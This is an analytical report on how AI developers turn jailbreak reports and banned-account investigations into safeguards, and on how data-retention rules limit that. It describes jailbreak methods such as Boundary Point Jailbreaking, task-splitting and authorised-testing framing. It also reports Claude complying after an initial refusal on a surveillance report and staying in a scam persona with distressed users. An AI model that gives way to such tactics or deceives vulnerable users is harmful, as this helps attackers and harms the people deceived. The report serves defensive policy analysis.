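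Rapid response works poorly against harms that take a single answer, because the damage may be done before the provider can react. It works better when an attacker has to keep using a jailbreak, or when people try out new jailbreaks on minor requests first. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know about rapid response may design jailbreaks to get around it. Their altered jailbreaks don't test this, because nobody adjusted them in response to the new classifier.

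Peng and two of his co-authors, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, later helped develop Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The developers of that system also used a language model to generate variants of known jailbreaks, but they did so before release instead of waiting for an attack. Neither Peng's team nor Piet's tried an obvious combination of their methods, which would use active monitoring to find the first example of an attack and proliferation to generate more.

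### Jailbreaks can be new without being complex

A provider needs fewer new examples if attackers aren't getting much better. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, argue that the complexity of real jailbreaks has a practical limit. They collected 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including WildChat and data from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, and analysed about 104,000 of them in detail.

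The team compared user messages on twelve measures, such as length, vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was to a language model. They reported differences as Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where a delta of 0.20 means that a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

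Only WildChat covered a long enough period to show a trend. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages barely changed from month to month. The toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 (a delta of −0.217) and mostly stayed lower, with a small rise in the last month. Creo and colleagues attribute both changes to updates of the underlying GPT models. They conclude that ordinary users are not in an endless arms race with developers, but warn that this could change if academics publish more sophisticated attacks and others copy them.

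This study's definition of a jailbreak is a serious weakness. The team counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automated scoring rated both the user's messages and the replies as toxic, whatever the user intended. That would include an exchange of insults, and could leave out a polite request for a nerve agent that got a calm, technical answer. The finding is therefore about toxic conversations, many of which have nothing to do with getting around a safeguard.

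Even if the finding of a limit on complexity holds for real jailbreaks, detectors would still age, because a new role-play can be as short and readable as last month's and still use phrases the detector has never seen. This fits the results of Piet and colleagues, whose detector lost accuracy on jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and shared on forums. A limit on complexity would help explain why the loss was gradual and why self-training could keep up.

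Averages also give little information about the most capable attackers, who increasingly use automated tools. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. It starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses and adds random distortions until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score and improves it while gradually removing the distortions. The method needs only the model's responses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of red-teaming.

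Old techniques also still work, at least against some models. In a test described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

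The developers of Grok and Gemini could evidently improve their safeguards a lot by using attacks that are already public. Anthropic and OpenAI have less to gain from public attacks, so they depend more on finding new ones. New attacks do exist; Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

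### From a report to a fix

Claude Fable 5 is a public example of rapid response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government responded to their report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

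By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocking the reported technique is the easier of the two tests that Peng and colleagues used, and Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions.

It isn't clear that the jailbreak deserved such an urgent response. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. In late June, CNAS noted that people still disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was, and argued that the government needed a standard process for assessing jailbreak reports.

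In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The grade combines scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
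- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, its grade is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum grade, which Anthropic can't lower but can raise, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Judging by Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have received a very low grade.

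The grade also depends on the date, so a stored attack can become less serious even while it still works. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

Anthropic intends the grade to determine how quickly it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

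The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale scores four similar qualities from zero to three. The forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the scale before then.

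A grading system helps only if reports reach the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Anthropic accepts reports of Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks from anyone, without requiring a confidentiality agreement, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

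## What abuse monitoring learns from real accounts

Unlike researchers who report a jailbreak to get it fixed, people running a scam or a hacking campaign hope the provider never notices them. The provider has to find their accounts itself, and a single conversation often doesn't reveal who they are or what they are trying to achieve.

### From a signal to a changed safeguard

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into computer networks, steal data and write ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that described the work as authorised security testing.

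Anthropic staff found the campaign through threat hunting, or searching for abuse without waiting for an alert. They banned the accounts and gave partners technical details that could help them recognise the same attacker. Anthropic then began building a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method for its routine enforcement.

Other investigations start with an automated alert or a tip. In October 2024, a North Korean group opened four accounts using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already exposed. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts before anyone entered a prompt, and the group abandoned the others. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. One tip came from a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other from OpenAI.

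Sometimes the new safeguard is built to detect one particular operator. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Anthropic expected the operator to return after the ban, so it built detections around their habits. Such a detector depends on records of that operator's behaviour, which nobody could have invented in advance, but it may be of little use against anyone else.

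Staff can't read every conversation, so they rely on summaries to decide where to look. Anthropic's tool Clio has a language model write a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details, then groups similar descriptions and gives each group a title. An investigator can scan the titles for something odd, such as many accounts asking for nearly identical code. Hierarchical summarisation summarises individual exchanges and then summarises those summaries, so one paragraph can show a pattern spread over hundreds of harmless-looking requests.

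Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that both methods, together with classifiers, helped staff detect and investigate the cases it describes. Clio also led staff to a Russian-speaking malware developer, whose malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

Clio groups conversations by topic, so it can reveal misuse that existing classifiers scored as safe. It is less likely to help detect misuse by a lone user whose requests resemble nobody else's or blend into a large group of ordinary ones.

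### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is neither complete nor random.

The team summarized each account's activity, then matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, from scouting a target to damaging it. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics and 482 more specific techniques.

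Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero on one part would not make the whole score zero. Somebody who builds working malware can therefore score highly even if investigators know of no victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

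Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for *lateral movement*, or getting from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques and got the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself and decide what to do next.

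In response, Anthropic updated Claude's classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and expanded its probes to cover behaviour that the study linked to high scores. It is also developing ways to detect patterns that ATT&CK doesn't cover, such as a model working through many steps of an attack without supervision.

Guru and colleagues don't say whether any conversations from the 832 accounts became training examples, and the changes wouldn't necessarily require it. Once developers know that lateral movement is a warning sign, testers can act it out on a practice network and a language model can write variations.

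### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise.

For example, suppose 400 lower-risk and 400 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the lower-risk accounts and 100 of the higher-risk ones, so a third of the sample is higher-risk. In the second half, it catches 200 lower-risk accounts again but 255 higher-risk ones, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

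Detection could explain the entire rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to lower-risk ones. That is a large improvement for six months, but possible for a team that was building new detectors throughout the year. The need for detailed records could also have contributed to the rise if investigators documented serious cases more thoroughly over time.

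The techniques changed much less than the risk scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common ones stayed largely the same. Searching for accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing attack tools became 12% less common. These changes are consistent with attackers working more inside live networks, but better detection could also explain them.

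The share of accounts above the boundary between low and medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The boundary must therefore be near the middle of the range of scores, where a moderate increase in typical scores could move many accounts across it. The scores also depend partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which the company could have changed during the year. The rise probably reflects some real change in behaviour, but the two percentages don't reliably measure how much.

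### A scam that no single exchange revealed

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report would be very hard for a classifier to detect from individual conversations. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time.

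Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles users saw. The rest belonged to gig workers, who could make live video calls and follow users on social media when someone wanted proof that they were real. A different company's model suggested replies for the workers. Users had a message allowance and bought coins to get more, so the studio had a reason to keep them talking.

Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Its standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They included rules never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls, but an honest role-play app might have similar rules for users who know they are talking to a machine. The deception depended on what the studio had told its users outside the chat.

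Evidence of the studio's intentions came instead from developer documents, which described a component that became active only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The system also kept track of which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic doesn't explain how it obtained the documents, but the studio's coding sessions with Claude are a likely source. An investigator would have to connect those sessions with the chats to recognise the scam, because the chats look innocent on their own.

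Training a classifier on the chats as examples of harm would probably make it worse, because it would learn to flag friendly role-play. The useful signals were in the account data, such as the many throwaway organisations and the proxy networks that the studio used to hide its location. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with Apple and Google. It doesn't describe a new classifier for this case, but says its broader systems for detecting account abuse often catch accounts on these proxy networks.

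In a small number of the sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm while reasoning but kept playing the persona. Refusal training could target this failure, and developers could write the training examples without using any victim's messages.

Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a romance scam that lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service, then asked them for increasingly large payments to complete "missions". The scammers used OpenAI's models to translate messages between supervisors and workers, and to write internal reports estimating how much money each target would pay. Those reports would be much easier to recognise as evidence of fraud than the messages to victims, which might pass for flirting.

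Some users disguise a harmful project by splitting it into pieces that look innocent. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into small web-development tasks over later sessions. Better training examples might help a classifier recognise some of these pieces, but others are ordinary programming whose purpose is clear only from the account's other sessions.

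### Toxin research that the classifier allowed

Two of Anthropic's biology cases involved a different problem, because the classifier was working as intended. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of peptides (short chains of amino acids) from animal venoms and a system for generating and improving new ones. The researcher said the aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also contained starting points for molecules that cause paralysis.

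The other researcher used Claude to redesign various toxins and to work on a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. They also had Claude help write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme, and told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and viral protein vague.

Anthropic designed its biological classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It did not design the classifier to block research on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, so most of the work in both cases went through.

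More training data would not solve this because people with good and bad aims may need the same help, as with penetration testing. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine intent in such technical work, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

The logs were still useful for deciding what to restrict, and for whom. In the venom case, Anthropic learned that the work belonged to a state-supported programme from information the researcher had given Claude. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That is a very small training set for a classifier, but policy staff can use these real examples when deciding which research needs extra checks.

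Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so a developer who treated every banned account as an example of dangerous biology would be training on a judgement that Anthropic did not make.

### One account can have many users

Account records can mislead investigators when several people share an account. One account in Anthropic's report was a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the proposal focused on weakening a virus.

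Stolen credentials cause similar confusion. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's tool mixed the attack traffic with the rightful owners' traffic. Separately, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

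If a provider labelled everything from these accounts as misuse, much of the training data would be mislabelled. Someone has to separate the harmful conversations from the rest, so a ban on a busy account may yield only a few usable examples. Other records may not exist, as with much of the traffic from the virus-research platform that used zero data retention.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

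OpenAI's 2026 reports cover several covert influence operations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a case that OpenAI published in October. Operators in Russia set up a research centre aimed at Latin America, and its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which helped OpenAI connect the centre to the wider campaign.

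OpenAI banned the accounts. It also announced bans in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A ban stops an account but doesn't necessarily improve a classifier. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states more generally that every operation OpenAI disrupts helps it refine its defences.

Google went somewhat further in February 2026, when its Threat Intelligence Group described using what it learned to strengthen "both our classifiers and model", though it didn't specify the changes. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) covers a later case in which a China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an automated hacking framework. Google disabled the group's assets while the group was still trying to build the framework.

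The table separates action against accounts from changes to safeguards in some of the main cases.

| Provider and date | Case | Action against accounts | Safeguard change described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Data extortion | Bans | Began a new classifier and another detection method |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 832 cyber accounts | Bans | Updated classifiers and expanded probes |
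| Anthropic, September 2026 | Software for conventional weapons | Bans | Launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Surveillance by Chinese security bodies | Bans | Is using the findings in new safeguards and model training |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Dating apps | Bans | No specific classifier change |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Fake research centre | Bans | None in CNA's account |
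| Google, September 2026 | Automated hacking framework | Disabled assets | None in Help Net Security's account |

The Chinese surveillance case bears most directly on refusal training. Claude at first refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic says it is incorporating these findings into model training but does not specify whether it will use the conversations themselves or write new examples.

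Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on work by Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates breaches for the organisations affected. Evidence from a victim's systems can reveal an attack whichever company's model the attacker used, so Google doesn't have to rely on its own model's logs. In one case Mandiant investigated, an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

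Providers can also reach different conclusions about the same trend. In September 2026, Google said it had not yet observed attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. The same month, Anthropic described attacks in which groups of AI agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision. The companies may have meant different things by "autonomous", since people still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases. By November, Google had titled its latest tracker "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

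### How much these reports can establish

Providers choose which cases to publish, and striking cases are a poor guide to everyday misuse. In early 2025, Anthropic described its examples as representative of broader patterns in its monitoring. By September 2026, it was saying that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel activity. The later description is more useful to anyone building a test set, who might otherwise treat the cases as a sample of what users do.

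None of the three companies publishes detection rates from before and after a change. Anthropic's new weapons classifiers are evidence that an investigation can lead to a new safeguard, but outsiders can't tell how many more harmful requests they catch or how many harmless ones they block. The investigation may have been only one of several reasons for building them.

The reports also don't show how much the providers missed. Outside tips could help estimate this. If researchers independently discovered 10 influence operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already found seven of them, its detection rate for that sort of operation might be around 70%. The estimate would be rough, since researchers are more likely to notice campaigns that post in public, but it would be better than counting bans. Anthropic identifies two cases that began with a tip but doesn't say how many tips concerned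 operations it already knew about.

Even a complete log records only what people typed, which may not be what happened. OpenAI could not verify the income that the romance scammers claimed. The operators behind the fake research centre asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that attackers often work across several platforms and sometimes use several AI models, so a single provider may have only part of the evidence.

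Outsiders can check some cases, particularly influence operations, because the results appear in public. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August promoted the International Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that UNICEF denied being one of the institute's partners, although the institute's website still listed it. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial. Private chats with scam victims are much harder for outsiders to check.

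The reports are therefore good evidence that particular kinds of misuse exist and that investigations sometimes change safeguards, but weak evidence of how common the misuse is or how well the changes work.

### Could red-teamers have found the same things?

Red-teamers could probably have reproduced many of the attacks. Anthropic says none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, and some attackers used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI. Red-teamers could run the same software against practice networks and record the results as training data for a classifier. They could also build a dating app, give Claude instructions like the studio's and see how it responds to a user in distress.

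In one case, an AI company that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting it. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic's red-teamers could have run a similar search first, although they might not have tried the same techniques.

Red-teaming is much less informative about what people choose to do. Testers a provider pays to attack networks might spend most of their time on lateral movement, because their goal is to get as far as possible. Only 6.5% of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude for lateral movement, although that figure has its own biases.

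A provider could test how much red-teamers would miss by giving them its products and policies from the start of a year, asking them to predict and act out the most likely kinds of abuse, and comparing their work with the cases that investigators had found by the end of the year. The red-teamers would need to be people who hadn't seen the investigators' findings. None of these reports describes such a comparison, so the claim that real accounts reveal kinds of misuse that red-teamers would overlook is plausible but untested.

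The need for data from real accounts is clearer when Anthropic is trying to recognise a returning operator. Testers could imitate the fake news from Bangladesh, and a language model could write thousands more examples, but Anthropic couldn't learn from these that a new account belongs to the person who ran the previous 29.

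## What each exclusion rule would remove, and what could replace it

Google applies something close to each of the three exclusion rules to different Gemini customers. If a developer uses the Gemini API, Google may train enforcement classifiers on the prompts it logs for abuse monitoring. If the developer uses Google Cloud, Google doesn't train any model on such logs. Google Cloud customers with a master agreement are also exempt from most of the logging by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also treat some customers differently from others.

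### What the terms allow now

The table covers ordinary accounts. Customers with zero data retention have separate terms.

| Product | May train the main model? | May train safety models? | How long the provider keeps the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal accounts | If the user allows it | Yes, if flagged, even after an opt-out | Up to 2 years if flagged, up to 5 if the user allows training |
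| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Unless the user opts out | Not stated for opted-out chats | Up to 30 days for temporary chats |
| Gemini app | If the user's Keep Activity setting is on | Not stated when the setting is off | 72 hours with the setting off, up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Not stated | Up to 30 days by default |
| Gemini API, abuse logs | No | Yes | 55 days |
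| Google Cloud, abuse logs | No | No | Up to 30 or 90 days, depending on the model |

Anthropic is the most explicit about flagged chats from personal accounts. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* allows the company to use them for "training models for use by our Safeguards team". When Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out consent, Wheeler (2025) pointed out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company could still process flagged content from users who opted out. For those users, the terms amount to model-only exclusion.

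A mistaken flag can therefore override a user's choice. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep a flagged one for two years and the safety scores for seven. Anthropic has listed the same limits for flagged chats from business accounts.

OpenAI's policy is less clear. *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells ChatGPT users that "we may use your content to train our models" unless they opt out. It makes no exception for flagged chats, but it doesn't say whether "our models" includes classifiers. If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, so opting out would not stop someone from using votes to poison the model, as Hillel and colleagues did.

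Google's notice for the Gemini app leaves a similar gap. With Keep Activity off, Google still uses chats, with help from human reviewers, to "help protect Google, our users, and the public" (Google, 2026), which could include training a classifier. The storage periods in the table come from Google (2025), and an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026) listed the same periods in June 2026.

Google has two rules for developers' abuse logs. *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, rules out training any models on the logs "besides those used specifically for policy enforcement". Google Cloud's rule has no such exception, and its abuse logs "won't be used to train or fine-tune any AI/ML models". A large provider can therefore run a commercial service without training any models on that service's abuse logs. But Google can still train classifiers on logs from its other products, so its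 example doesn't show that safeguards would lose little if the rule applied everywhere.

OpenAI has not used API data to train or improve its models since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. If this policy covers classifiers, OpenAI couldn't run its 2022 labelling loop on API traffic today without customers' permission.

Even for customers with zero data retention, AI providers usually keep some data. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results and can store content when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

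### What each rule would take away

A log can supply attack examples or harmless examples, help set a threshold, serve as a test set, or reveal new harms. The next table lists which of these uses each safeguard would lose. "Measured" means an experiment compared results with and without such data. "Reported" means a provider has described using live conversations, or findings from them, for that purpose. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the rule and the safeguard work.

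| Safeguard | Model-only exclusion | All-training exclusion | No retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Attack and harmless examples (inferred) | Attack and harmless examples (inferred) | Also the test set and new harms (reported) |
| Misuse classifiers | Nothing (inferred) | Attack and harmless examples (measured) | Also the test set and new harms (reported), and part of threshold-setting (inferred) |
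| Abuse monitoring | Nothing (inferred) | Attack and harmless examples for automated detectors (inferred) | Also the test set (inferred) and new harms (reported) |

Excluding misuse logs only from model training looks like a small loss. Irpan and colleagues stopped most jailbreaks in their tests with about a thousand made-up examples. WildTeaming took only tactics from real users' chats, and language models wrote the training text. But nobody has trained the same model with and without misuse logs, so the size of the loss is a guess.

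The only measured entry concerns self-harm, which is a very different case from weapons. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, training on labelled live traffic greatly improved self-harm detection, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of misuse logs from that of other traffic. For weapons, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work well with mostly synthetic training data, so excluding misuse logs from all training would probably reduce their performance only slightly.

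A provider that adopts all-training exclusion has to decide whether setting a threshold counts as training. We assume in the table that it doesn't, because a threshold is a single number and can't reveal anyone's conversation.

A provider could do some threshold-setting even without retaining the text of any exchange. Suppose it records only the classifier's scores for a million exchanges, then sets the threshold at the score that 1,000 of them exceed. It then knows that the classifier would flag about 0.1% of similar traffic, but without the text it can't tell how many of those 1,000 flags were mistakes.

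All-training exclusion would have a limited effect on abuse monitoring. An investigator couldn't train a detector on the records of the operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts, but could still read those records and write a rule by hand to recognise the next such operator.

### How logs can reach the model through a classifier

Model-only exclusion keeps conversations out of the model's training data, but they can still influence the model indirectly:

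1. The provider trains a misuse classifier on its logs.
2. While training the next model, the provider uses that classifier to score the model's answers.
3. The training makes answers with good scores more likely, so the model picks up the classifier's preferences, including any that came from the logs.

Suppose the old model began its answers to borderline questions with a long disclaimer, and reviewers marked most of those conversations as harmless. A classifier trained on them might learn to treat disclaimers as a sign of safety. If that classifier then grades the new model's answers, it will give a higher reward to those with disclaimers. The new model would pick up the habit without training on any of the old model's conversations.

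Published accounts describe parts of this route. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that depended on a safety score, and Anthropic may change its reward models when detection systems find harmful answers. Neither company has said whether the graders learned from logs. WildTeaming is a weaker example. It used OpenAI's moderation service to select the real chats it studied, and OpenAI had trained that service on live traffic. Conversations from OpenAI's users therefore indirectly helped determine which tactics went into another model's training data.

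A safety score carries very little information, so it is unlikely to pass on anyone's medical details. But a provider may use the classifier to score millions of answers, and that many scores can teach the model a consistent preference. The indirect route therefore raises more concern about poisoning, or about a model shaping its successor, than about privacy.

Google's wording for the Gemini API might already forbid also using a safeguard classifier to grade Gemini's answers during training, because the classifier would then arguably not be "used specifically for policy enforcement". Anthropic's wording limits which team may use the classifier, but Anthropic's policy staff help decide how to train Claude, so the wording doesn't clearly prevent the classifier from being used as a grader.

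A provider could prevent logs from influencing a model's training through a classifier by keeping two classifiers. It would train one on logs and use it only to screen live conversations. It would train the other on synthetic data, red-teaming and conversations that people had agreed to share, and use it to grade answers and filter data during the model's training. The provider would also need to record how it labelled the second classifier's data, because labels from the first classifier would carry information from the logs into the second.

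For weapons, this would take little extra work, since a mostly synthetic classifier already exists. For self-harm or hate, a grader trained without live traffic might be much less accurate, judging by OpenAI's 2022 results. A newer model that takes a written policy as input would probably narrow the gap. The grader would also disagree at times with the classifier that screens live conversations, and users would notice when the classifier blocked answers that the grader had rewarded.

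Logs can also influence a model through tests built from them, but much less. If developers use such a test to choose the best of 16 versions of a model, the logs affect only which version they keep, and that choice carries as much information as the answers to four yes-or-no questions. A rule could reasonably ban graders trained on logs while allowing tests built from them.

The influence of people who read the logs is harder to exclude. An investigator who reads about a new scam in the logs may suggest a change to the policy used to train the next model. Only a rule against retaining any logs would prevent this, and it would also prevent the provider from learning about the scam.

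### When the records are missing

Anthropic's biological classifier could block the chikungunya request without a stored record, because it runs while the model is writing. A rule against retaining logs would leave the classifier running, but Anthropic would have fewer ways to improve it.

Zero data retention limited what investigators could learn about the other users of the reseller platform behind the request. Much of what they found probably came from accounts that the platform's developers held outside that arrangement. After the bans, Anthropic found that the platform's users were still reaching its models through partners with zero data retention. Claude was also helping to edit write-ups of the chikungunya research that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had advanced beyond a funding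 proposal.

Investigators could learn much more about a researcher who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers protected Anthropic's stronger ones. From the messages, Anthropic judged that the plan was at a very early stage, that the group probably had physical access to virus samples, and that Claude's help was mostly clerical, conclusions it could not have drawn from a count of blocked requests.

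Anthropic concludes that it can't offer its models safely for advanced biology without checking who users are and retaining some data. Outside biology, its report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and prepare tender documents. Each request looked mundane, but briefings to the manager's director openly described routing goods through other countries to evade European trade controls. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. To notice that, a provider needs some record of how the key's real owner normally uses it.

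A record of misuse doesn't always have to include the prompts. Someone who sends hundreds of variations of one jailbreak will probably produce an unusual run of classifier scores, which a provider can store on their own. OpenAI asks developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each of their users, so that it can block one person instead of the developer's whole organisation. If an organisation repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold, OpenAI sends a warning and can then cut off access, usually after seven days.

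Scores and identifiers would not have exposed the procurement manager, whose individual requests would have scored low. They also depend on the developer's honesty, because OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them, and a reseller hiding its customers could make them up.

### The case against keeping records

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models, introduced in June 2026, also covered customers who previously had zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

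Anthropic later explained that some of these customers had rules about who could see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Adding another company that holds their data could also mean notifying every client and changing contracts. Training was not their main worry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that Anthropic would not train on the stored data, so excluding the data from all training would not have met their objection.

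Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the stored conversations, normally after an automated flag, and keeps a log of access that the reviewers can't alter. This makes casual snooping less likely, but someone could still steal the data, or a court could demand it.

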